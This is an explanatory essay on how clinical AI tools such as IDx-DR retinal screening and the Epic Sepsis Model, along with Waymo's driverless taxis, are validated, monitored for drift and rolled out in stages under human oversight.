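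If the researchers exclude patients whose images the software rejects, sensitivity is 54 out of 60, or 90%. If they count those patients as misses, it is 54 out of 100, or 54%. If the clinic also refers everyone whose images are rejected, 94 of the 100 ill patients get a referral, but so do 160 people without the disease.

Let *s* be the sensitivity on patients whose images the software can read, and *r* the share of ill patients whose images it can't. Sensitivity is *s* if researchers exclude patients with rejected images, (1 − *r*)*s* if they count them as misses, and (1 − *r*)*s* + *r* if the clinic refers them. The last figure rises as the software rejects more patients' images and would reach 100% if it rejected everyone's, so the figure means little without the number of referrals.

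In 2018, IDx-DR became the first AI system in any field of medicine to win FDA approval to make a diagnosis without a doctor. In its main trial, in American primary care, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for disease that was more than mild, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (Jukić, Pavan and colleagues, 2025). Both figures exceeded the FDA's benchmarks, which Duggal and colleagues give as 85% and 82.5%.

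Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues later tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a specialized diabetes centre in north-east Germany (*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, 2025). Staff could not get the required set of photographs from 133 patients, and the software rejected the images of another 438. The remaining 1,145 patients, or two thirds, got a result. The table compares the example with this clinic, using numbers calculated from the published figures. "Ill" here means having more than mild retinopathy.

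| | Example | IDx-DR in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,716 |
| Ill patients | 100 | 313 |
| Ill patients without a result | 40 | 130 |
| Ill patients the software found | 54 | 165 |
| Sensitivity if researchers drop patients without a result | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity if they count them as misses | 54% | 53% |
| Sensitivity if the clinic refers them | 94% | 94% |
| Patients without a result who were not ill | 160 | 441 |

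The software would find about half of the ill patients by itself, though a hospital manager who read only the 90% figure might expect it to find nine in ten. With a strict referral rule, the clinic would send 900 of the 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist. That would spare the ophthalmologists nearly half of their examinations and miss only two patients with severe disease.

The German clinic did not widen patients' pupils before taking photographs, which must have increased the number of refusals. The software was only slightly stricter than an ophthalmologist, who could read the photographs of 1,217 patients, compared with the 1,145 for whom IDx-DR gave a result. Using eye drops would probably have reduced refusals more than loosening the software's cut-off.

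Published studies often give only the most flattering count. The 2019 test on Thai images included only readable ones. Brant and colleagues' main accuracy figures also leave out unreadable photographs, although they report separately how many ill patients received a referral. Poschkamp and colleagues complain that many studies use collections of high-quality images. Researchers have a practical reason to leave out unreadable photographs. If they judge the software against doctors who look at the same photographs, nobody knows whether a patient with an unreadable one is ill. Poschkamp and colleagues knew because ophthalmologists had examined every patient in person, through widened pupils. Such examinations cost more than grading photographs, but a study needs them to find out which patients are affected when the software cannot read an image.

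Some of the needless referrals may also be useful. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* explains that programmes usually refer people with unreadable images because half of them have a significant eye problem. A cataract, for example, clouds the lens and spoils the photograph. Some of the 160 people in the example would learn that they had a treatable condition other than the one the clinic was screening for.

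Referral protects patients only if they attend the follow-up. In a Rwandan trial included in a review by Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, 51.5% of patients screened with AI support attended within a month, against 39.6% of those whose results came from human graders. The reviewers think more patients attended because they got their results immediately. Even so, if half of the referred patients in the example attended, a doctor would see only 47 of the 100 who were ill. Duggal and colleagues tried to phone 64 people their programme had referred and reached 28. Only nine of the 28 had followed the advice, and five of those nine had gone to places that offered no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

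A program can also score poor images instead of refusing them. RetCAD, a Dutch product that Poschkamp and colleagues ran on the same German photographs, gives every picture a disease score from 0 to 5 and a quality score from 0 to 100. Below a quality score of 25, it recommends a referral but still reports the disease score. With the manufacturer's cut-offs, RetCAD detected only 70% of the ill patients who had photographs. When the researchers referred everyone with a disease score above 0.1, it detected 94% of them, but specificity fell from 94% to 69%.

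With that change, the clinic would have referred 766 patients, compared with 900 using IDx-DR, and would again have missed two with severe disease. But the researchers chose the cut-off and measured the result on the same patients, so RetCAD would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They warn that other populations may need a different cut-off.

### A check that accepts almost everything

In India, Duggal and colleagues found the opposite fault. They invited five companies to test their software on photographs from a low-cost camera in public clinics, and three did. The researchers chose the best of the three products, had the company improve it for four months, and then used it on 343 patients at a community health centre in Punjab.

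The software accepted 682 of the patients' 686 eyes as readable. Human graders judged 50 of the eyes unreadable, but the software accepted 46 of those and rejected only 4 (8%). Of the 50, 21 had cataracts, and the software accepted all 21.

A patient whose cataract hides her retina needs a doctor more than most people do, but this program would have graded her photograph as if it were readable. A product brochure could still present the software's results for 99% of eyes as a strength. The usual accuracy figures may not reveal the problem, because graders who can't read a photograph can't say whether the software graded it correctly. A buyer should therefore ask how many unreadable photographs the software accepts, as well as how many photographs it refuses.

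The program also made mistakes on eyes that the graders could read. It found 79% of the cases that needed a referral, but only 26.5% of the cases of macular oedema. A better image check might have prevented some of these errors. *Automated Identification of Different Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, which tested software on photographs from a handheld camera, suggests that even slight losses of quality may explain some wrong answers on photographs that had passed as good enough.

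### Conditions that nobody listed

A sharp, well-lit photograph can pass the quality check and still miss disease. The cameras in Brant and colleagues' study capture a 45-degree view of the retina, which can leave out disease near the edge. A clear result also does not mean that the eye is healthy, because the patient may have an eye disease unrelated to diabetes. Another study, cited in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, found such disease in 44% of people in a remote screening programme. Builders know about both limits and can state them, but patients will benefit only if someone tells them.

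Other conditions surprise the builders. Ng gives the example of a nurse in a Thai clinic who could not get a single clean picture of a retina, so she took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis from the pair. A doctor could look at both halves and judge, but the software was designed for one complete image.

Patients can also differ from those in the training data in ways that no quality check measures. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of such programs in practice, describes software that was trained on retinal images from Chinese patients and then used in Australia, where its specificity was lower for Aboriginal Australians than for other Australians. In Duggal and colleagues' study, an FDA-approved product dropped out because early results showed low specificity, so its approval did not guarantee that it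 would work in Indian public clinics with a cheap camera.

One response is to have the software measure how much each image differs from the images it was trained on, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. In a common version, the program turns every training photograph into a list of numbers and records how those numbers usually vary together. It then calculates how far a new photograph's numbers are from that pattern and rejects the photograph if the distance is too great.

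Take a program that uses only two numbers, such as brightness and redness. Let *a* and *b* be a photograph's brightness and redness, each measured in standard deviations from the training average, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two. The squared distance is

*d*² = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

Suppose bright photographs in the training set are usually also red, with a correlation of 0.9. A photograph that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both brightness and redness has a squared distance of about 2.4. One that is equally bright but 1.5 standard deviations below average in redness has a squared distance of 45. If the measurements follow a bell curve, 99% of the training photographs score below 9.2, so the second photograph is very unusual.

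Both photographs would pass separate written limits on brightness and redness, because neither value is extreme by itself. The distance reveals the odd combination without the builder having to anticipate it. The red message in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' pricing experiment similarly flagged an odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The technique has drawbacks. A cut-off that rejects 1% of ordinary photographs would have rejected 6,000 in a programme of 600,000, on top of those that failed the quality check. The software may also read an unfamiliar photograph correctly, or misread a typical-looking one because the disease is faint. And the distance depends on what the program measures. If it measured only brightness and redness, it would not detect that a new camera blurred the smallest blood vessels. Real systems use hundreds of measurements, which makes such gaps smaller but harder to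 describe.

Who receives the warning also matters. The skin-lesion program in Ventura and colleagues' 2026 experiment showed users how closely each picture resembled its training data, yet their trust did not become better calibrated as they went through the cases. All the participants saw this score, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it. But most patients don't know what to do with a similarity score of 40. The clinic would probably gain more by retaking the image or sending it to a specialist when the score is low, as it already does when a photograph is blurred.

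Builders can test a detector by giving it pictures from other cameras, eyes with cataracts or photographs of something else entirely, and counting how many it stops. These tests only cover problems that somebody has thought of. In Brant and colleagues' random samples, specialists look at ordinary cases, so they don't have to guess in advance what might have gone wrong, including any gradual change in patients or equipment. But severe disease is rare, and the sample contained 146 such cases over four and a half years, or about eight a quarter. If ARDA's sensitivity had suddenly dropped from 97% to 80%, the specialists would have expected to find one or two undergraded cases in the next quarter's sample, and could easily have attributed them to chance.

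## The Epic Sepsis Model: checking and monitoring a hospital alarm

Severe eye disease is so rare that random checks may be slow to reveal a drop in a screening program's accuracy. Hospital alarms produce far more data. The Epic Sepsis Model scores every patient every 15 minutes, which adds up to 38,400 scores a day in a hospital with 400 patients. Staff can tell within days if the alarm starts going off more often, but they need much longer to find out whether its warnings are correct.

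Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute. Early fluids and antibiotics save lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

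Epic Systems sells the electronic record system used by more than half of American hospitals. Its sepsis model reads each patient's record, including vital signs and laboratory results, and gives a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert appears on a nurse's or doctor's screen.

Version 1, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, a close relative of the credit scorecard. It multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds up the results to get a total *z*, and converts that into a probability:

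probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of −2.75 gives a probability of 6%, or a score of 6. The University of Michigan's hospital used 6 as its threshold, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

### The vendor's figures and Michigan's

Epic built version 1 of the model on 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. By 2021 about 170 of its customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Outsiders had little public evidence of how well it worked. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan doctor and researcher, complains in ContagionLive's *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools* that without an independent evaluation, a hospital can't know how far to trust a vendor's confidential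 information sheet.

Singh's team carried out an external validation, which tests a model on data from a different place or time than the data it was built on. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital showed live alerts on only two or three units at the time, and the researchers excluded stays on those units, so the alerts could not have changed the care they were studying.

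Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%). At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so its PPV was 12% (843 ÷ 6,971). The AUROC was 0.63, far below Epic's figures.

Most of the gap seems to come from how Epic and Michigan defined success. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out scores that crossed the threshold only after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients.

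The timing matters because version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics at 10:00, the patient's score jumps at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. The model would appear to give 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that measured this effect. The model scored 87% when the researchers counted all its predictions, but did no better than chance when they counted only those made before any treatment or test for sepsis.

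Version 1 did little better in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in 2023. The model caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases that began within six hours, and 7.6% of its alerts were followed by sepsis within that time. That share rose to 31.4% when the researchers counted sepsis at any time during the stay. But half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

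### Epic's reply

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement from Epic disputing the 2021 study. Epic said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one with fewer false alarms. Each health system has to tune the threshold for its own staff.

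Choosing a threshold locally is good advice, but it addresses only half of the criticism. Raising the threshold above 6 would have reduced the number of alerts, but the model would have missed at least the 67% of cases it missed at 6, and probably more. Lowering it would have caught more cases while flagging more than 18% of patients. The model's AUROC, which takes every possible threshold into account, was a poor 0.63.

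Epic also argued, more convincingly, that live alerts would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom the model had flagged but who did not get antibiotics in time. That is one such patient for every 38 flagged. At five minutes per check, finding each of the 183 would take about three hours of nursing time, which may be worthwhile for a disease this deadly. However, this calculation assumes one check per patient. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports 109 evaluations per case if staff respond to every alert and look for sepsis in the next four hours.

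A hospital that rejects the model will also need another way to look for sepsis, and a mediocre alarm can still be better than the one it replaces. It is therefore fair to ask how the model compares with older methods. According to Epic's own figures in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the model flagged 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older set of simple criteria for spotting sepsis, and was also more sensitive.

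### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of the model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also tune it with data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

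*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
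| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and threshold. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. In Epic's own tests, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures were close to what outsiders found.

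MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC, but an alert there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common, which raises the PPV. The thresholds also differed greatly. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan's alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and at Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory's nurses would have had many more false alarms. Version 1's performance had also varied between hospitals, and was worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

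The last row of the table raises the same problem as the unreadable photographs in eye screening. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count has come back, because those scores are unstable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. If we count them as misses, sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to 0.60 × (1 − 0.301), or 42%, and at Emory to 54%. Doctors may recognize many of these patients, who are already very ill when they arrive, but a hospital shouldn't expect the alarm to help with them.

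Unlike version 1, version 2 often warned clinicians before they had started testing for or treating sepsis. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in suspected sepsis), the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases the model caught, the median time from warning to first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

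The comparison may make version 2 look better than it is. All four health systems had tuned it to their own patients before using it, so the results don't apply to a hospital that installs it as delivered. Its alerts were also live, while version 1 ran in the background. The study counted a patient as septic only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a version 2 alert could prompt the orders that helped it count as correct. Wong and colleagues point out that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. They did not measure whether the new version saved lives, a question better suited to a randomized trial.

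### Counting patients and counting alerts

A nurse deals with alerts one at a time, but most studies of sepsis models give each patient a single result. In a preprint from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 by individual prediction and by patient on the same 31,951 hospital visits. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them.

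Using the usual method, the researchers took each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and every other patient's highest score at any time. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the PPV was 14.5%.

They then checked the model at every hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission. At each check they took the patient's highest score in the past two hours and looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC averaged 0.62 and the PPV was 4%.

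The PPV gives the number of false alerts for each true one. Out of *A* alerts, PPV × *A* are true and (1 − PPV) × *A* are false. Dividing the second by the first cancels *A*:

false alerts per true alert = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

By the usual method, this is 0.855 ÷ 0.145, or about 6. By the hourly method, it is 0.96 ÷ 0.04, or 24.

Suppose a woman develops sepsis 40 hours after she is admitted. Her score is above the threshold at ten hourly checks on the first day and at four in the eight hours before the sepsis begins. The usual method counts her as one success and leaves out the first day. The hourly method counts four true alerts and ten false ones, which is closer to what her nurses would experience.

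The usual method also uses the time sepsis began, which nobody knew in advance, to choose which of a patient's scores to test. And the short visits of patients without sepsis make the model look more accurate. Half of them left within 4.7 hours, which gave them little time to set off a false alarm, while half of the septic patients stayed for more than 6.8 days. By the second day these easy cases have gone home, and the model has to distinguish the patients at risk from others who are also quite ill.

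An AUROC of 0.62 is probably too low an estimate for other hospitals, because Tufts used the standard version of the model without tuning it. Every site in the four-system study had tuned its model, and the AUROC there fell much less when Wong and colleagues counted predictions, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Staff would still have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

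Both counts are valid, but they suit different uses of the score. If a hospital uses the score to put patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay, it should count patients. By that count, four to eight alerts per case were enough in the four-system study. If each alert calls a nurse to the bedside, the hospital should count alerts, because each one interrupts the nurse's work.

Overall figures can also hide large differences between patients. Among Tufts patients without sepsis, the model raised a false alarm for 32% of those over 69, compared with less than 1% of those under 34. A geriatric ward would have had a much higher false alarm rate than the overall specificity of 87.6% suggests.

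### Why muting made the alarm worse

Many hospitals mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off, so that the same patient doesn't trigger it repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

Muting removes some of the most useful alerts along with false ones. Suppose a man's score crosses the threshold at 8:00. A nurse examines him and finds nothing alarming, and the system mutes his alarm until 16:00. He starts to deteriorate at noon and has sepsis by 16:30. The 8:00 alert counts as false because sepsis began more than eight hours later. An alert at noon would have given four and a half hours' warning, but the alarm stays muted until 16:00, which leaves only half an hour.

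This happens often because patients who will develop sepsis tend to look ill beforehand. They are more likely than other patients to set off an early false alarm, so their alarm is more likely to be muted when sepsis develops.

Wong and colleagues found that muting the alarm for eight hours after an alert would have substantially cut the number of alerts at all four sites, though most of the remaining alerts were still false. A hospital might get some of this benefit with less risk by letting a muted alarm go off again if the score rises well above the level that first triggered it. The hospital would have to test that rule on its own records, because a muting rule can change the alarm's performance as much as a change to the model can.

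### Running the model silently first

Tufts gathered these figures before any nurse had seen an alert from version 2. It was running the model in silent mode, meaning the software scored live patients and stored the results without showing them to clinical teams.

Running a model in silent mode can reveal problems that stored records can't. A stored record contains the blood count, but it may not show that the result took 90 minutes to reach the system on a busy night. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, a 2026 editorial about prediction models in general, says that external validation on old data doesn't show whether a model's inputs are available when staff need a prediction. Most of the articles it introduces report work that had not reached silent testing, which the editorial calls shadow testing.

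After a few weeks of silent scoring, a hospital can compare the scores with what happened to the patients and work out how many alerts each threshold would have produced. If a ward has time for 20 extra checks a day, it can choose the threshold that gives about 20 alerts a day and see how many sepsis cases it would have caught. Different parts of the hospital may need different thresholds. Aquino, in CAP Today, describes a hospital that set version 1 to alert at a score of 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards.

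In silent mode, clinicians never see the scores and can't act on them, so the results show how well the model predicts what would have happened anyway. But silent mode can't show whether nurses will respond to the alerts or start to ignore them. To address this, MetroHealth validated the first version of the model and then tried it live in clinical practice, according to Epic's director of nursing.

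Hospitals that already depend on an alarm may not be able to silence it for a test. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently, but the four health systems needed live sepsis alerts for patient care. They switched to version 2 and kept version 1 running silently. This let them compare the two versions directly on the same patients, and other hospitals could do the same after any update.

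### April 2020

A model that passes every test before launch can still fail when the patients change. Michigan's hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient in March 2020. Within three to four weeks, nurses reported so many sepsis alerts that the hospital switched them off. Earlier alerts had also distressed nurses for reasons beyond workload. MedCity News (2021) describes concern that each warning made nurses wonder whether they were failing the patient.

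In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the nurses' impression was right and whether other hospitals had seen the same thing. They compared alerts before and after the first Covid-19 case in each of four health systems.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
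| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

The researchers offer two possible causes. One is dataset shift, a change in the data a model receives that makes its past performance a poor guide. Epic built the model before Covid-19 existed, and a new disease could produce high scores in patients without the kind of sepsis the model was meant to find. The other is that patients were sicker. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which sent many fairly healthy people home, and had filled some of the beds with people gravely ill with the virus.

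The cancellations alone can't explain the figures. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of 6,634 people. The remaining increase must have come from new or sicker patients, dataset shift, or both. The researchers could not separate these causes because they did not check which alerts were correct. The distinction made little difference to nurses at the time, since accurate alerts take as much of their time as false ones. The researchers add that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted unsuitable steps for a Covid-19 patient.

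### Designing a monitor

At Michigan, nurses did the monitoring, and they did it well. But a hospital could have seen the change earlier by plotting numbers it already had.

The simplest tool is a control chart, which factories have long used to watch for faulty production. The hospital works out the average number of alerts per day in a normal period and investigates any day that falls outside set limits. If alerts occur independently of one another, the standard deviation of the daily count is roughly the square root of the average. With an average of 100 alerts a day, it is 10, and a limit three standard deviations above average is

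100 + 3 × √100 = 130

In normal conditions, the daily number of alerts would exceed 130 less than once a year, so staff can take it seriously when it does. A lower limit of 70 is also useful, because a sudden fall may mean that laboratory results have stopped reaching the model. Real counts usually vary more than this formula predicts, since one very ill patient can set off several alerts and weekends differ from weekdays. The hospital should therefore calculate the standard deviation from its own records. If it is 15, the upper limit becomes 145.

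Daily limits are poor at catching slow changes. If the true average rises gradually from 100 to 110 alerts a day, a single day has only about a 3% chance of exceeding the limit of 130, and the hospital might not notice for a month or more. Weekly totals reveal the change sooner. Their limit is 700 + 3 × √700, or about 779, and at an average of 770 alerts a week the chart would probably give a warning within three weeks.

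It also helps to plot the share of patients with an alert. In the eight weeks before the first Covid-19 cases, this share averaged 9.0% across the 24 hospitals, and it varied so little from week to week that its upper limit would have been about 10.3%. It rose above that limit, to 10.6%, in the week after the week of the first case. The number of alerts did not pass its own limit until two weeks later. The early signal would have shown only that the hospitals were emptying, which is no reason to switch off the alarm, but it would have given Michigan's staff a week or two to look into the alarm before nurses found it intolerable.

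To investigate a breach, staff need to know what the model received as well as what it produced. The log should include every score and its inputs, any missing inputs, the model version and threshold, whether the alert appeared or was muted, who responded, and what they did. Recording each patient's age and ward lets staff see whether the change is confined to one group.

| Measure | When the hospital knows it | Example of a trigger |
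|---|---|---|
| Patients without a current score | Within minutes | More than 5% for an hour |
| Alerts per day | Same day | Above 130 or below 70 |
| Share of patients with an alert | Same day | More than three standard deviations from normal |
| Share of alerts that staff act on | Within days | A fall of one third |
| Sensitivity, PPV and AUROC | After weeks | AUROC below 0.72 |

Most of these triggers are only illustrations. The last comes from *SMART* (2026), a proposed standard for documenting clinical AI. Its sample plan for one model includes a quarterly review, and a new validation if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the prevalence of the illness changes by more than 10%.

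Accuracy comes last in the table because the hospital has to wait for outcomes. Septic patients in the four-system study typically stayed for six to eleven days, and someone then has to work out from cultures, antibiotics and organ function whether and when each patient had sepsis. Small numbers of cases cause further delay. A hospital with 90 sepsis cases a month can measure a sensitivity of 60% only to within about 10 percentage points, so a real fall to 50% could easily look like chance in the first month.

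The alarm also affects the outcomes used to judge it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, explain that clinicians act on predictions to prevent what the model predicted, so a successful warning can look like a false one. Suppose 100 patients set off an alert, 20 of them would develop sepsis without treatment, and early treatment prevents it in 10. The measured PPV is then 10%, although 20% of the alerts were correct. Alerts can also raise the measured PPV, as Wong and colleagues feared, if they lead doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that define sepsis in the records. If the PPV changes after launch, the hospital should check whether treatment has changed before it blames the model.

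### Who gets the warning, and who can switch the model off

A warning on a chart helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, recommends a committee that includes experts on the AI system and on how staff will use it, and that agrees on a checklist and a monitoring process with the developer. Michigan had such a committee, the Clinical Intelligence Committee, which Singh headed. In Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh says that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts and need a way to deal with surges.

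A committee that meets monthly is too slow for a surge that makes an alarm unusable in a week. A hospital could instead report any breach of the daily limits to an on-call doctor who knows the system and to the senior nurse on duty. They would first check for a broken data feed, then look at a sample of the day's alerts to see whether the patients were really ill. Either could raise the threshold or pause the alerts at once, and the committee would review the decision within days. Nurses should be able to call the same people directly, because a chart of alert counts can't show that staff have stopped reading the alerts.

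The hospital should also decide in advance what will replace the alarm during a pause, such as regular checks by bedside nurses. The model can keep running silently so that staff can check whether the number of alerts has returned to normal, and whether the suppressed alerts were correct, before they turn the alarm back on.

### How many hospitals check

Surveys suggest that most American hospitals now evaluate at least some of their prediction models. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their records system in 2024. Of those, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated it after launch, according to Healthcare Dive. Fewer hospitals did so for most or all of their models, so a hospital that had tested a scheduling tool but not its sepsis alarm could count as having evaluated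 its AI.

MedTech Dive reports lower figures from a study of a 2023 survey, which asked hospitals about testing models on their own patients' data. About 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on local data, and 44% for bias. The later, higher figures may reflect real progress, a looser question, or both. Both sets of figures are also self-reported, and few hospitals would want to admit that they had installed an alarm without testing it.

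Three quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several bodies shared responsibility for evaluating predictive AI. Sharing the work brings in more expertise, but a nurse who gets too many alerts can be unsure whom to call. Small hospitals may find the work hardest, since tuning a model, testing it silently and monitoring it all require staff who can analyse data. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025, and they had a strong reason to do that work because the newer version had outperformed version 1 wherever Wong and colleagues compared the two.

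## Driverless taxis: expanding automation in stages

A driverless taxi acts by itself, whereas a sepsis alarm only advises a nurse, and a hospital can run it in silent mode before she sees any alerts. The taxi's mistakes can kill people within seconds, so builders start on a few familiar streets with a trained person in the driver's seat, then expand automation in two ways.

A driverless taxi company can expand automation in two ways. It can give the car more of the work, mainly by removing the person who could take the wheel. It can also widen the car's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the car is designed to drive, by adding freeways, fog or another city. The ODD can also limit speed and hours. A car that drives itself around one dry suburb is highly automated in a narrow domain, while ordinary cruise control works on almost any open road but leaves nearly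 everything except speed to the driver. If a company removes the driver and adds freeways on the same day, and crashes increase, its engineers will struggle to tell which change was responsible.

### Waymo's stages

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began testing on public roads in 2009. By late 2020 its cars had driven over 20 million miles, most of them with a trained operator on board, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022) describes its plan for downtown Phoenix, where employees would hail rides with a specialist behind the wheel before selected members of the public could do so.

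The process has since become routine. In each new city, Waymo compares the car's driving with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software if necessary, according to the company's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). It then removes the specialist but at first carries only employees. Waymo (2026) announced this stage in July for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In Dallas, people on a waiting list could ride from February 2026. Nearly 150,000 had done so by 4 August, when Waymo opened the service to anyone with the app.

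Dallas riders still could not use freeways, because Waymo had not yet tested there without a driver. Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025) reports that the company tested on freeways for more than a year, with employees and their guests on board, before offering freeway rides to some paying riders in three other areas. Waymo also goes back a stage when it introduces a new vehicle. In 2026 it put specialists in its Hyundai Ioniq 5s, although its other models were already driving without them.

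Carrying employees first limits the risk to passengers, but a cyclist in the next lane can't choose whether to take part. For the cyclist, the big change comes when the specialist leaves the car. Opening the app to everyone mainly adds cars and miles.

In unusual situations, a Waymo car can still request information about its surroundings from a remote worker, so the company also has to test the quality of those answers.

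### What the company checks before each step

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the 12 criteria Waymo uses to decide whether new software is ready. For one, engineers test the software in conflicts that other road users start and compare its performance with a model of a sober, attentive driver. For another, they predict collisions per million miles and compare the result with an adjusted human rate. Other criteria cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and cars that stop where they block traffic.

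A specialist on each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether and how to release the software. The board can exclude dense fog from the ODD, introduce the update to part of the fleet first, or cap the number of miles in each city. If engineers think there could be up to 0.3 serious crashes per million miles, a cap of one million miles limits the expected number to 0.3, compared with three for a cap of ten million. The cap limits the harm if the engineers are wrong, though it doesn't make the car any safer.

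Favarò and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, don't publish the numerical targets. The board weighs the 12 criteria together, and none automatically outranks the others, though single events have blocked releases. Outsiders therefore know what Waymo measures but not what results would delay a release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to show that a car is ready.

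Waymo also writes a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car is safe enough for its intended use. The certified safety experts who write it work for Waymo, though they did not develop or run the tests. Their work may help Waymo convince itself that the car is safe, as Ng recommends, but it reassures outsiders less than an independent examination would.

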